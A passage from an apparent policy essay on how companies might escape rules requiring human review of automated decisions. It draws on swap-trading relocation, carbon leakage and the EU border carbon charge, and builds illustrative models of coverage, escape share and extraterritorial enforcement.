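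Under the CFTC's July 2013 guidance, a foreign branch of an American bank remained subject to most of the rules, although it could sometimes comply with equivalent foreign ones instead. A foreign subsidiary, even one wholly owned by an American bank, was largely exempt when it traded with non-American clients, unless the parent guaranteed its trades. *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation* (Levinson, 2015) reports that parents guaranteed virtually all such contracts at the time, so the guarantee must have seemed a safe test.

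The banks then removed the guarantees. By mid-2014 the five largest had changed "hundreds of thousands" of contracts, according to a derivatives lawyer whom Levinson cites. Some clients objected because they would have no claim on the parent if the London affiliate failed. One hedge fund's lawyer said JP Morgan had told the fund to sign or find another bank. But the prices clients paid hardly changed, which suggests that many still expected the parent to step in. If they were right, the banks had removed a promise from the contract but kept much of the risk. A lender does something similar when it adds an employee's signature to a machine's decision.

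American banks' recorded monthly trading in one large wholesale market for euro interest-rate swaps fell by nearly 90% between January 2013 and August 2014, from over $1 trillion to $125 billion. According to Levinson, the banks were trading as actively as ever. Their trades now went through London affiliates, so the data counted them as European.

Beylin (2020), in *Designing Regulation for Mobile Financial Markets*, compared CFTC data on swaps under American rules with data on what American banks and their subsidiaries held worldwide. Over about four years from late 2013, the interest-rate swaps that dealers held under American rules (the wholesale market) fell from over $300 trillion to just over $150 trillion, but American banks' worldwide holdings barely fell. Customers' holdings under American rules (the retail market) rose from about $64 trillion to $75 trillion. These are notional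 amounts, which are used to calculate payments and are far larger than the money at risk.

If the whole fall were due to relocation, the leakage rate would have been close to 100%. It was probably lower, and Beylin has since become more cautious about the cause. In *Has Dodd-Frank Improved or Impeded Swap Markets?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he explains that the rules also shrank the recorded total without any relocation. Suppose A has a swap with B, B has the same swap with C, and C has it with A. The three swaps cancel out, so clearing them together can reduce the recorded total to zero. The rules required this kind of clearing and netting. Declines at JP Morgan and Bank of America also began well before the rules took effect, while Citigroup and Goldman Sachs peaked afterwards.

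Gandré, Mariathasan and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence of relocation in *Unintended Consequences of the Global Derivatives Market Reform*, which uses Federal Reserve data on the foreign subsidiaries of the five largest American dealers. They found that trading moved abroad after the American rules, particularly to countries with weaker rules. Their headline figure, that banks moved "up to 60 percent" of this activity, is the extreme case, not the average. Citigroup held almost all its interest-rate swaps in the United States in 2010 and later shifted more than 60% of them abroad.

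By the end of 2015, the five banks' foreign subsidiaries held more than $45 trillion of interest-rate swaps, including some that predated the rules. That is far less than the $150 trillion fall in Beylin's data, so relocation to these subsidiaries probably explains only part of the fall. The two figures come from different datasets and dates, so their ratio is not a reliable leakage rate.

The industry denied that this was an escape. ISDA's *Summer reading* (2015), a reply from the derivatives industry's main association, points out that any trade with an American client still had to follow American rules. The London affiliates also had to follow European rules, and their foreign clients often preferred not to deal with both sets. American bank executives similarly told Levinson that European exchanges were refusing to let them trade because the exchanges wanted to stay outside the CFTC's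 jurisdiction.

This is a good answer for a French company that wanted a swap under French rules. It is less convincing for the risk to American taxpayers, because a large loss in London could still bring down the parent in New York. Even without a guarantee, a bank may rescue a subsidiary to protect its reputation. Whether the swaps escaped therefore depends on which purpose of the Act is at issue. The same applies if a European lender moves its decisions to a country with its own human-review rule. The lender would be outside European law, but the applicant might have lost nothing if the foreign rule required an equally good review.

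The CFTC reacted slowly. It wrote to the five banks about the missing guarantees, according to American Banker's *Bank Moves to Avoid Overseas Swap Rules Watched by Treasury*. In June 2015 its chairman, Timothy Massad, proposed that the banks' foreign units follow American collateral rules for one category of swaps. Fox Business' *CFTC Looks to Close Swaps Loophole for Large Banks* reports that he wanted to cover these units even when their parents were not explicitly responsible for the trades. The CFTC proposed a wider rule in October 2016 but had not finished it when the administration changed three months later.

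Other countries' rules may have done more to bring trading back. Gandré and colleagues describe a slight reversal between 2015 and 2019, as Europe and several emerging economies caught up with the American reforms. The United States had lost business partly because it reformed first. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects AI rules to create a similar tension between arbitrage and fragmentation, and thinks this could lead countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules.

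### Carbon leakage in models and in trade data

Carbon leakage occurs when a climate policy cuts emissions in one country but raises them in another, for example because a steel buyer switches to a foreign mill. Most estimates are forecasts from economic models. Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?*, combined 310 estimates from 25 studies. Without a border adjustment, which is a charge on the carbon emitted in making imported goods, estimates of leakage typically ranged from 5% to 25% of the domestic cut, with a mean of 14%. With a border adjustment, they ranged from −5% to 15%, with a mean of 6%. A negative figure means that emissions abroad also fell.

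On those averages, a policy that cut 100 tonnes of emissions at home would add 14 tonnes abroad, or 6 with a border charge. That eight-point difference somewhat overstates the charge's effect, because the models with and without it also differ in other ways. When Branger and Quirion controlled for those differences, the charge reduced leakage by about six percentage points.

Observed leakage has been smaller than the models suggest. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, looked for changes in trade after the EU introduced its emissions trading system in 2005 and found no evidence that it had caused leakage. This does not refute the forecasts, because emission allowances were cheap for much of the period and the EU gave many manufacturers free ones to stop them from leaving. Europe had not yet tried the policy described by a model that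 assumes a high carbon price and no free allowances.

Part of the forecast carbon leakage also has no counterpart in human review. When a large economy burns less oil and coal, their world prices fall, and other countries burn more. This happens even if no factory moves, and a charge on imported steel does little to prevent it. A lender in Lyon that automates fewer refusals does not make automated refusals cheaper in Brazil. Only the other part of the leakage, in which production moves or foreign competitors gain customers, is relevant here.

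### What carries over to decisions about people

Moving an AI decision abroad costs far less than moving a steel mill, and is much closer in cost to moving a swap. A lender needs a contract with a foreign affiliate, a secure way to send the files and perhaps a few staff. If cost were all that mattered, companies would move many decisions abroad to escape human-review rules.

But a company leaves only if moving is cheaper than its other options. Take the lender for which genuine review costs €1 million a year and relabelling costs €25,000. If sending the decisions abroad costs €300,000 a year and frees the lender from the rule, it saves €700,000, but relabelling them at home saves €975,000. The lender therefore has little reason to move unless its regulator has become good at detecting nominal review. If a country improved its inspections, more decisions could then move abroad even though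 its rule had started to work.

British banks could not fake compliance with capital requirements as easily as companies can fake human review, because a regulator can check a bank's capital in its accounts but can't easily tell whether a reviewer has read a file. A study of human review that counted only decisions moved across a border would therefore miss fake reviews, which are probably the largest kind of leakage.

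How fast companies move business matters mainly because it affects how leakage can be measured. Banks moved most of their euro swap trading in less than two years, and a lender could redirect applications faster than that. Data on outstanding American swaps became available only in late 2013, after the first rules had taken effect, so Beylin's comparison has no proper "before" period. A regulator that wants to measure leakage from a human-review rule should start collecting data before the rule applies. It is already too late to do this for the EU's new right to review credit decisions, which took effect in November 2026.

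The lack of data is a bigger obstacle. The FSA and the Bank of England had quarterly figures on each bank's capital requirement and its lending by industry. Traders noticed the missing swaps because the rules themselves required dealers to report trades. No comparable register shows how many loan refusals or job rejections a person has reviewed. Without one, a fall in automated refusals at home could mean that lenders introduced genuine review, moved the decisions abroad or named someone as a reviewer in title only.

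Better records would make a test like the British one possible. In California, for example, a researcher could compare employers just above the revenue threshold for the state's rules on automated decisions with similar employers just below it, which are exempt. If unreviewed rejections fell in the first group and rose in the second, the rules would probably be shifting those rejections to exempt employers. Someone would still have to check which reviews were genuine, perhaps by reading a sample of files.

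The location of customers does more than any other factor to make human-review rules hard to escape. Beylin argues that rules protecting customers are harder to escape than rules about dealings between financial institutions, because they usually apply based on where the customer is as well as where the company is. A bank can book a trade with an Ohio pension fund through London in an afternoon, but the fund is still American. To escape the rule, the bank would need the customer to move too, and customers rarely gain enough from moving, especially if the rule was meant to protect them.

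The woman in Lyon will not move to Singapore to avoid a human review of her loan application either. The British borrowers also stayed at home, but they went to foreign branches because those branches would lend to them. A lender without human review might offer her a faster answer or a slightly lower rate, but the lack of review itself is unlikely to attract her, since most applicants never learn about it.

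The banking and swaps evidence suggests two gaps would remain. One is a legally exempt competitor in the same market. An American worker in a self-funded health plan is already in much the same position as a British company borrowing from a foreign branch, except that the employer chose the plan. The other is the wholesale side of AI decisions, where a scoring company sells to a bank or a recruiter abroad sends a shortlist to an employer. These suppliers don't deal directly with the applicant and can move more easily, as swap dealers did. The SCHUFA judgment and the AI Act's rule on output used in the EU matter because they apply to these suppliers.

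These comparisons suggest that a 33% leakage rate would be too high for ordinary lending to European consumers if it counted only relocation, but could easily be too low if it also counted relabelling. The comparisons don't give a leakage rate for human review, so this is a judgement that good data could overturn.

### Do strict rules drive AI companies away?

Technology companies often warn that strict rules will make them leave. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects several of these warnings and argues against them. OpenAI told the American government in 2025 that regulatory arbitrage would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. It also told the British government that companies choose where to train their models partly by "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". In a survey by the industry group Tech Nation, 43% of British founders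 said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad.

The survey figure measures founders' intentions, not how many later moved or how many would have considered moving without any new rule. In its own evidence to Parliament, Tech Nation emphasised shortages of specialist staff and of money for growing companies, and described an exodus to the United States. A founder who moves there to raise money has not necessarily left because of regulation. Abiri makes a similar point about the EU, citing the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames its technology gap with the United States mainly on fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets.

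Companies have also made threats they did not carry out. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI still sells its products there. Whether the threat was sincere or a bargaining position while the EU was still writing the law, it was poor evidence of what the company would do.

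Temporary withdrawal is better documented than permanent departure. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in the spring of 2023 after an order from the privacy regulator, then restored it about four weeks later with changes to its privacy information and controls. Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant in June 2024 because of a dispute over training on users' posts, and released a limited version the following March. In China, which also has strict rules, Baidu held back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months while regulators completed a mandatory security assessment, according to a study that Abiri cites. By March 2025, 346 generative AI services had registered under the Chinese system.

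When a large market imposed a rule they disliked, the companies in these disputes delayed, changed the product and came back, though none of the disputes was about human review. Uber also changed its practices and stayed in Europe.

People can lose out when a product is delayed, and supporters of regulation should not ignore that. People in Italy had no official access to ChatGPT for a month, and some may have lost something useful. But a company that stops offering a service in a country leaves honestly, unlike the American banks that kept trading swaps through London.

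Abiri goes further and argues that good regulation can help companies innovate. Much of his evidence comes from other industries. British financial companies that tested products in a supervised trial scheme, known as a regulatory sandbox, received authorisation 40% faster than under the regulator's standard process. American regulators' median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress introduced industry fees and later reforms.

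These examples show that companies do better under an efficient regulator than a slow one, but not that they prefer regulation to no regulation, or that they would stay if a neighbouring country offered none. The sandbox was also open only to selected companies, so its successes may partly reflect the quality of those companies. Abiri acknowledges that badly designed rules do harm, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which by one estimate raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. The same Act included the swap rules that sent trading to London.

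Wider evidence on flight mostly supports Abiri. A 2016 review by Bruce Carruthers and Naomi Lamoreaux, cited by Beylin, found that predictions of flight from strict regulation "have seldom been realized in practice". A 2017 review of environmental rules, cited by Abiri, concluded that their effects on competitiveness were generally small. Swaps are the clear exception. Banks could move them by changing contracts, and they kept the same foreign clients and saved a great deal in compliance costs. Anyone who predicts that an AI rule will cause flight should have to show that it creates similar conditions.

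Some AI rules might push activity abroad. A rule on how companies train models applies where the training happens, so a developer could rent computers in another country and still sell the finished model worldwide. OpenAI's warning to the British government, made in a consultation on copyright, was about this kind of rule. It may be correct for training rules and still be very little evidence about rules that require human review.

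A human-review rule, by contrast, still applies to a company that moves its headquarters. If a lender moved its headquarters from Paris to Dubai, France might lose jobs and tax revenue, but the lender would still owe its applicants in Lyon a review. Abiri's own example is Tesla, which he says California's emissions rules helped create. Tesla moved its headquarters to Texas in 2021, but California's rules still apply to the cars it sells in California.

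## How much escape a review rule can bear

A human-review rule can still protect most of the people it was written for even if some decisions move to foreign affiliates, exempt competitors and outside providers. How many decisions can move before that protection is lost depends on how well companies review the ones that stay. A small model shows this trade-off, using illustrative numbers because the data to estimate them don't exist for any real market.

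### Coverage

Let L be the escape share, the share of all decisions in a market that have escaped the rule. Let q be the share of the remaining decisions that get genuine review. The rule's coverage, the share of all decisions that get genuine review, is (1 − L)q. If 30% of decisions escape and half of the rest get genuine review, coverage is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. Out of 100 applicants, 30 are outside the rule, 35 are inside it but get a nominal review or none, and 35 get the genuine review the legislature intended.

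The leakage rate for the same market is higher than the escape share. This calculation assumes that nobody reviewed any decisions before the rule and that the total number of decisions stays the same. Unreviewed decisions inside the rule's reach fall by 65, from 100 to 35, and 30 appear outside it. The leakage rate is 30 ÷ 65, or 46%. The general formula is L / (1 − (1 − L)(1 − q)), where the denominator equals the escape share plus coverage.

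| Escape share (L) | Genuine review among the rest (q) | Coverage | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 18% | 36% |
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 11% |
| 30% | 50% | 35% | 46% |
| 30% | 90% | 63% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 67% |

A rule's leakage rate alone is not enough to judge it by. A rate of about a third, like the one economists measured for British banks, is possible whether the rule covers 18% of decisions or 63%.

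Coverage is also less sensitive to legal classification. The 35 applicants who get no genuine review are currently inside the rule. If a court held that their employer had successfully relabelled those decisions so that the rule did not apply, the escape share would jump to 65% and the leakage rate would jump too. Coverage would stay at 35%, since nothing would have changed for the applicants.

Suppose a legislature wants at least 40% of all decisions to get genuine review. If q is 90%, the rule can lose up to 56% of decisions and still meet the target. If q is 50%, it can lose only 20%. If q is 30%, it misses the target even if no company escapes.

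In the 35% example, raising q by ten percentage points increases coverage to 42%, while cutting the escape share by ten points increases it only to 40%. Even if better inspections drove some companies abroad, raising q from 50% to 90% would still improve coverage unless the escape share rose from 30% to above 61%.

### What experiments say about reviewers

No experiment measures q directly. Researchers can observe what people do with AI advice, but not how many companies give their reviewers the time and files to check it.

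*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on hiring and lending by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, to represent job performance, and decided how much of a sum of money to pay back, to represent repaying a loan. The researchers trained AI models on the results.

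In the summer of 2023 they then asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Of the professionals, 460 chose without AI, 474 had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those with AI advice which model they had.

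The professionals picked the applicant the AI preferred only about 55% of the time, even when it graded that applicant two points higher. They followed the fair model no more often than the generic, discriminatory one. Most would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time, and those with AI advice earned no more than those without it. The advice still affected gender bias in their choices. Professionals without AI tended to favour women, those with the fair model showed no gender bias, and those with the generic model discriminated against women.

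The Joint Research Centre's own summaries seem to disagree. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) warned that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination. Both can be right, because a model that only weakly influences each choice can still change which group loses out over thousands of choices.

About 45% of the choices went against the AI, but this doesn't show that they were genuine reviews, because someone tossing a coin would go against it half the time. These professionals met much of the definition of genuine review, since they had full authority to decide and saw the same information about each applicant as the model did, but their reviews weren't very good.

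Coverage therefore overstates how well a rule protects people. Suppose companies in a market issue 100,000 refusals a year, of which 5,000 are wrong. With coverage of 35%, a person genuinely reviews about 1,750 of the wrong ones. If reviewers catch 40% of the errors they see (another invented figure), they correct 700, or 14% of all wrong refusals.

Other experiments found that people relied on AI too much. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which seeing a model's score did not make participants' decisions more accurate and sometimes widened racial disparities, because they anchored on the number. In another experiment, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. Judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their old habits, so a test in a tool's first month could be misleading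 about its effect.

The Joint Research Centre's study also left more room for independent judgement than most offices do. Its participants chose between two strangers, whereas a loan reviewer usually starts with a refusal and has to justify overturning it. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals described their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. If their employer set a speed target, they would probably meet it.

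Even with a complete record of a review, it can be hard to tell whether the AI swayed the reviewer too much. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that judging this requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. In hiring there may be no agreed answer, because EU discrimination law depends heavily on context and the AI provider's statistical measure of fairness does not bind the reviewer. Kaya and Bogers (2026) compare human, AI and AI-assisted recruiting, and note that few studies do so.

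So q has to be estimated from companies' files. For Cigna's batches, at 1.2 seconds a denial, it must have been close to zero. It could be 80% or more at a company that records what its reviewers read and is inspected regularly. The 50% in the example is a placeholder, and is probably too high for a rule that nobody checks.

A regulator could get better figures at modest cost. If inspectors drew 400 reviewed cases at random and judged 120 of the reviews genuine, they would estimate q at 30%, give or take about 4.5 percentage points. To find out whether the genuine reviews catch mistakes, the inspectors could slip refusals they know to be wrong into the queue and count how many the reviewers reverse.

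### Why large companies leave first

An escape route has fixed costs, such as lawyers, a foreign affiliate and a secure way to send files. If these come to €500,000 a year and escaping saves €2 per decision (four minutes of an employee's time at €30 an hour), the route saves money for any company that makes more than 250,000 decisions a year.

In a hypothetical market of 100 companies, ten make 1,000,000 decisions each and ninety make 20,000 each. Each large company leaves because it saves €2 million, four times what the route costs. Each small company stays because it would save only €40,000, less than the route costs. Only 10% of companies leave, but they make 10 million of the market's 11.8 million decisions, or about 85%. If half of the remaining decisions get genuine review, below 8% of the market's decisions are covered.

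A regulator that surveyed these companies would find 90% of them still under the rule. It could easily mistake that figure for the share of decisions still covered, because companies are easier to count than decisions, and the count of missing audits in New York was also of employers.

The ninety small companies may not stay under the rule for long either. Together they could save €3.6 million a year by escaping it, so a provider could set up one escape route for €500,000 and sell it to all of them for €0.50 per decision. The provider would take in €900,000, and each customer would still save €1.50 per decision. Even thirteen small companies would together save enough to cover the route's fixed cost. This is a good reason for rules to cover suppliers as well as the companies that use them.

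Large companies are also easier to punish. A large lender has assets, a reputation and a regulator that already knows it, and the GDPR's maximum fine rises with turnover. If expected penalties came to €1.50 per decision, escaping would save only €0.50 per decision. A company would then need more than 1,000,000 decisions a year to profit, and the ten large companies would just break even. Penalties that grow with the number of decisions deter large companies much better than a flat fine, which they can treat as one more fixed cost.

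### When one departure leads to another

So far each company has decided alone. But a lender that pays for reviews may lose customers to rivals that have stopped paying for them and can charge less or answer faster.

Let c be the cost of review per decision and k the cost of escaping per decision, including expected penalties and any charges at the border. Let t be what a complying company would lose per decision if all its rivals escaped. If a share x of them have escaped, it loses tx. Escaping pays when c + tx is greater than k.

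If c is €2 and t and k are both €3, complying costs €2 at the start, when nobody has left, and escaping costs €3, so everyone stays. If 20% of rivals leave, complying costs €2.60, which is still cheaper than escaping. Once more than a third have left, complying costs more than €3, and the rest leave too.

If k is below €2, companies leave whatever their rivals do. If k is above €5, no company gains by leaving, even if all its rivals have left. Between those values, the market can settle with every company covered by the rule or with none covered, depending on the market's history.

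For example, a court might accept one escape route, and an appeal court might reject it a year later. If 40% of companies left in the meantime and k then returned to €3, complying would cost each remaining company €3.20, so they would leave too. Once every company had left, even raising k to €4 would bring none back, because a company that returned alone would pay €5 to comply. At the start, a k of €3 had been enough to keep everyone in. A government should therefore quickly close a route that is becoming popular, even if few companies have used it so far.

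Real companies don't all face the same k. Suppose k is spread evenly across companies, from €1 to €7. The sixth of companies with a k below €2 leave immediately. Their departure raises the cost of complying for the others, so a few more leave, and the process stops when a third have left. Competition has doubled the share that escapes, but two-thirds of companies stay. If the government then added €1 to every company's k, no company would gain by being the first to leave, and in this version those that had left would gradually return.

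Company size complicates this again. In the market of 100 companies, the ten that left handle 85% of the decisions. If customers respond to volume, complying costs the small companies about €4.54 per decision. Building its own escape route would cost each one €25 per decision, so without a shared provider they stay under the rule, lose money and perhaps close or sell to a large rival.

The weakest of these numbers is t. Few borrowers would change lenders to save €2 on an €8,000 loan, so tipping seems unlikely in ordinary lending. It is more plausible in services with thin margins and large volumes. For example, a recruiter that screens job applications for a few euros each might have to charge noticeably more if it reviewed every rejection.

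### What the model leaves out

The model treats q as fixed, although companies choose between genuine review, nominal review and escape. As more companies escape the rule, their rivals still under it have a stronger reason to skimp on review, so q probably falls as L rises. Coverage would then drop faster than the formula suggests.

It also assumes that nobody reviewed decisions before the rule. If 20 of the 100 applicants had already been getting genuine review, the rule that now covers 35 would have added only 15, and the leakage rate would be 30 ÷ 45, or 67%. The assumption of constant volume also leaves out honest exits, such as a lender that makes fewer machine decisions because it has dropped its scoring software.

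Every decision counts equally, whether it concerns a mortgage or a phone contract, and every escaped decision counts as unreviewed, even if another country's rule covers it. The value of t could be negative if applicants believed a lender that advertised human review and valued that review enough to choose the lender.

### Published models of AI regulation

Few game-theory models of AI regulation let companies move between countries. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, a 2025 paper that models users, developers and regulators, leaves relocation and competition between regulators for future work.

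Lancieri and two co-authors do put relocation at the centre of their game, which they describe in words instead of equations. A government regulates conduct at home. Companies comply, withdraw, or move the activity abroad while still serving the same customers. The government then tolerates the escape or extends its law to cover the activity abroad. They argue that moving costs digital services little but is relatively rare, partly because companies expect the government's response. In the notation above, k already includes that expected response.

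In a shorter account of the same work, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold write that "often" some companies comply while others evade. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile unless evasion is common in a few industries and rare elsewhere. They also define evasion as moving abroad, so neither description covers relabelling at home. Unlike the tipping model, their game includes a foreign government that wants the business. That government can cut taxes and loosen its own rules to attract well-paid jobs and exports, as they say Ireland did, and so lower k for everyone.

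Companies might instead apply the strictest rule everywhere. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains when a company would rather sell one EU-compliant product worldwide than maintain two versions. Companies could well do this with software design, where a second version costs extra. They are less likely to do it with human review, because they pay for each review and save money wherever they skip it. Lancieri and his co-authors doubt that Europe's AI rules will spread this way and expect fragmentation.

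*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates companies that learn from experience and copy profitable rivals. Each market has 80 companies, which choose among seven strategies ranging from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. The share of companies that ended up just inside the legal line was 36.7% when the rule was vague and 41.1% when it was precise and machine-readable. Harm to consumers was also higher under the precise rule, at 0.202 on the simulation's scale compared with 0.175.

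He then tried two remedies. Adjusting the rule whenever harm rose reduced harm to 0.194 but barely changed how many companies stayed at the line. A design that kept the same audit budget, made audits less predictable and triggered intervention when consumers were being harmed reduced harm to 0.177. Most of that gain came from checking for harm. The share of companies using the most loophole-dependent strategy rose slightly, from 11.4% to 12.6%. He chose the costs and harms of each strategy instead of estimating them, and companies in the simulation cannot relocate, so it shows only that such behaviour is possible. It is still a warning for rules like Colorado's, which specify exactly what evidence will exempt employers. A regulator there should also check whether qualified applicants are being rejected.

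Two other models reach different conclusions about rules for the companies that use AI. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a developer builds a general system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety requirement on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than no requirement, because the developer leaves more of the safety work to the specialist. Stronger, well-placed requirements can improve safety and leave both companies better off. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), several competing companies use one provider's AI model, and rules on those companies do not reduce anyone's safety investment. The risk is that overly strict rules will make them stop using the provider's model.

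The disagreement matters because most human-review rules apply to the deployer. If the backfiring result holds, a vendor might spend less on accuracy once its customers have to employ reviewers, and careless reviewers would then face more errors. If the other result holds, the main risk is that some employers stop using AI screening, which is classed as an honest exit in the leakage count. Neither model includes a reviewer who only pretends to review. PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* notes that American states have mostly regulated uses such as hiring and insurance, so they would be the natural place to test which result is right.

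*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that an advantage for early movers can push companies to deploy AI too soon, but that companies may also wait to learn from a rival's experiment. Companies could approach escape routes the same way. A cautious lender has good reason to let a competitor test an arrangement in court first. The escape share would then start low and could rise suddenly after a favourable judgment, so a regulator could infer little from a low share in the first year.

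Models of races between countries also reach different conclusions. RAND finds that incentives will keep favouring faster development of human-level AI until countries create ways to coordinate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about a pause on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant tasks. In its model, two countries choose between racing, with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing. If the harm from a catastrophe is large enough compared with the prize, each country prefers to pause whatever the other does. If the harm is somewhat smaller, it can be stable for both to pause or for both to race, much like in the middle range of k.

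The hopeful result holds only when a catastrophe would hurt both countries, so it does not apply to human review. A country that hosts a lender's software earns fees and taxes from it, while the people wrongly refused loans live elsewhere, so the host country has little reason of its own to require a review.

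## Border and extraterritorial measures

A country that hosts a lender's software has little reason to protect borrowers elsewhere, so the country where the borrowers live has to act. It can extend its law to foreign companies, make them appoint a local representative, or hold their local customers liable. It can limit exports of personal data or require the software to run within its borders. It can also put a charge or condition on imported decisions, and it can accept decisions from countries with equivalent rules. Every measure except the last works by raising k, the cost of escaping the rule.

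Suppose again that a lender in Lyon refuses 100,000 applicants a year. Genuine review costs it €1 million, nominal review at home costs €25,000, and sending the decisions abroad costs €300,000.

### Extending the law abroad

Extraterritorial scope is the easiest measure to enact, because the legislature only has to write that the law covers decisions affecting people in its territory, wherever the company is based. The GDPR and the AI Act both reach foreign companies this way. In principle, this stops companies from escaping the rules by moving abroad. The burden falls mainly on suppliers, since one with customers in 30 countries may have to follow 30 different review rules.

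Extraterritorial measures fail when a company abroad ignores them. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-recognition database from photos online. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €30.5 million in September 2024. Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU, and called the decision unenforceable. The French regulator had already fined it €20 million in 2022, and added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had not shown that it complied. If a company thinks it has a 1 in 50 chance of having to pay a €30.5 million fine, its expected cost is €610,000.

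A mandatory local representative gives the regulator someone to contact. The GDPR requires one from many foreign companies that have no office in the EU, and in 2021 the Dutch authority fined the website Locatefamily.com €525,000 for not appointing one. But as this case shows, a company that ignores the rest of the law can ignore this duty too. Europe's privacy regulators also interpret the law to mean that the representative does not have to pay the company's fines.

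Requiring suppliers to pay a security deposit would help. A supplier that handles 100,000 refusals a year could deposit €1 million, the cost of reviewing them all. But a small, honest supplier might not have that much money to set aside, and somebody would still have to stop local companies from buying from suppliers that never paid the deposit.

### Making the local customer liable

A legislature can instead treat the local customer as if it had made the decision itself. In 2021, Sweden's privacy regulator fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) because officers had used Clearview unlawfully, and Clearview's location made no difference.

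Customer liability closes both the relocation and outside-provider routes, because the customer is liable whoever the supplier is and wherever it works. The main burden is checking suppliers, which falls hardest on small customers. A legislature could protect small customers from liability if they buy from a supplier with independently verified records, unless they had reason to suspect the records were false.

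The measure fails if there is no local customer, for example when a foreign app lends directly to people in Lyon. It also does little if the customer wants superficial reviews, because the customer then has every reason to accept a supplier's assurances without question. The law should therefore cover what the customer should have known as well as what it knew.

### Keeping the data or the software at home

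Limits on data exports have a practical advantage because they bind the company sending the data, which is within the regulator's reach. The fines can be large, as Uber's €290 million penalty for its transfers shows.

Some of these limits already require human review abroad. Companies often send personal data out of the EU under standard contract terms that the European Commission published in 2021. If the recipient decides for itself how to use the data, the terms forbid it to make solely automated decisions with significant effects, unless the person has explicitly consented or the recipient's own law allows such decisions and protects the people affected. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human review, and can enforce this term against the recipient. A supplier that signs the terms must therefore let the applicant in Lyon obtain a review, even if its own country doesn't require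 one.

It might be that nobody checks whether the supplier keeps its promise. Stricter limits could also leave a foreign reviewer with too little of the file to do the review.

A stricter rule, often called localisation, requires companies to run the system within the country. This prevents them from using a foreign server and lets inspectors visit the machine, but the owner can still control the system from abroad, and keeping the server in the country does not make a reviewer read the case file.

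Localisation can also harm the people it is meant to protect if the best model runs abroad. In the earlier example of 100,000 refusals, 5,000 were wrong and reviewers corrected 700 of them. A worse local model that wrongly refused another 1,000 people would more than cancel that gain.

### How the EU charges for carbon in imports

The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) is the most developed border measure of this kind. European steelmakers need an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity have had to account for the emissions released abroad in making them. Economists' models suggest that such a charge roughly halves carbon leakage.

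An importer must first obtain authorisation, unless it imports less than 50 tonnes of cement, iron and steel, fertilisers and aluminium, according to HSF Kramer's *Operationalisation and simplification of the EU CBAM*. It then declares its imports each year and surrenders one certificate per tonne of embedded emissions. Certificates for 2026 imports go on sale on 1 February 2027, according to Silva (2026), *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*. Their price follows the auction price of European allowances. It was €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026, according to Carbon Risk's *What constitutes an “effectively paid” carbon price?* (2026).

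An importer of 1,000 tonnes of steel would need 2,000 certificates if the mill emitted 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. These cost €150,720 before deductions. The EU deducts an amount to reflect the free allowances it still gives its own producers. It also deducts any carbon price the mill paid at home, so a price of €20 per tonne of emissions would save the importer €40,000.

The importer has to prove the 2 tonnes. According to National Law Review's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), an accredited verifier must normally visit the mill in the first year and at least once every two years after that. The verifier can be based outside the EU. An importer without verified figures has to use a default value for the product and its country of origin, plus a mark-up. If the default were 2.5 tonnes and the mark-up 10%, the bill would rise to €207,240. The importer would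 pay €56,520 more without proof, so it has a strong reason to get the mill's records, even though no European inspector could compel the foreign mill to produce them.

A company can also avoid the carbon border charge on steel by importing goods made of steel instead. On 1 December 2026 the member states and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the charge to 417 such products from 2028, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). The European Commission had proposed about 180. Its proposal would also let the Commission impose default values where it had good evidence of abuse, unless the importer supplied better documents.

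### A charge for an unreviewed decision

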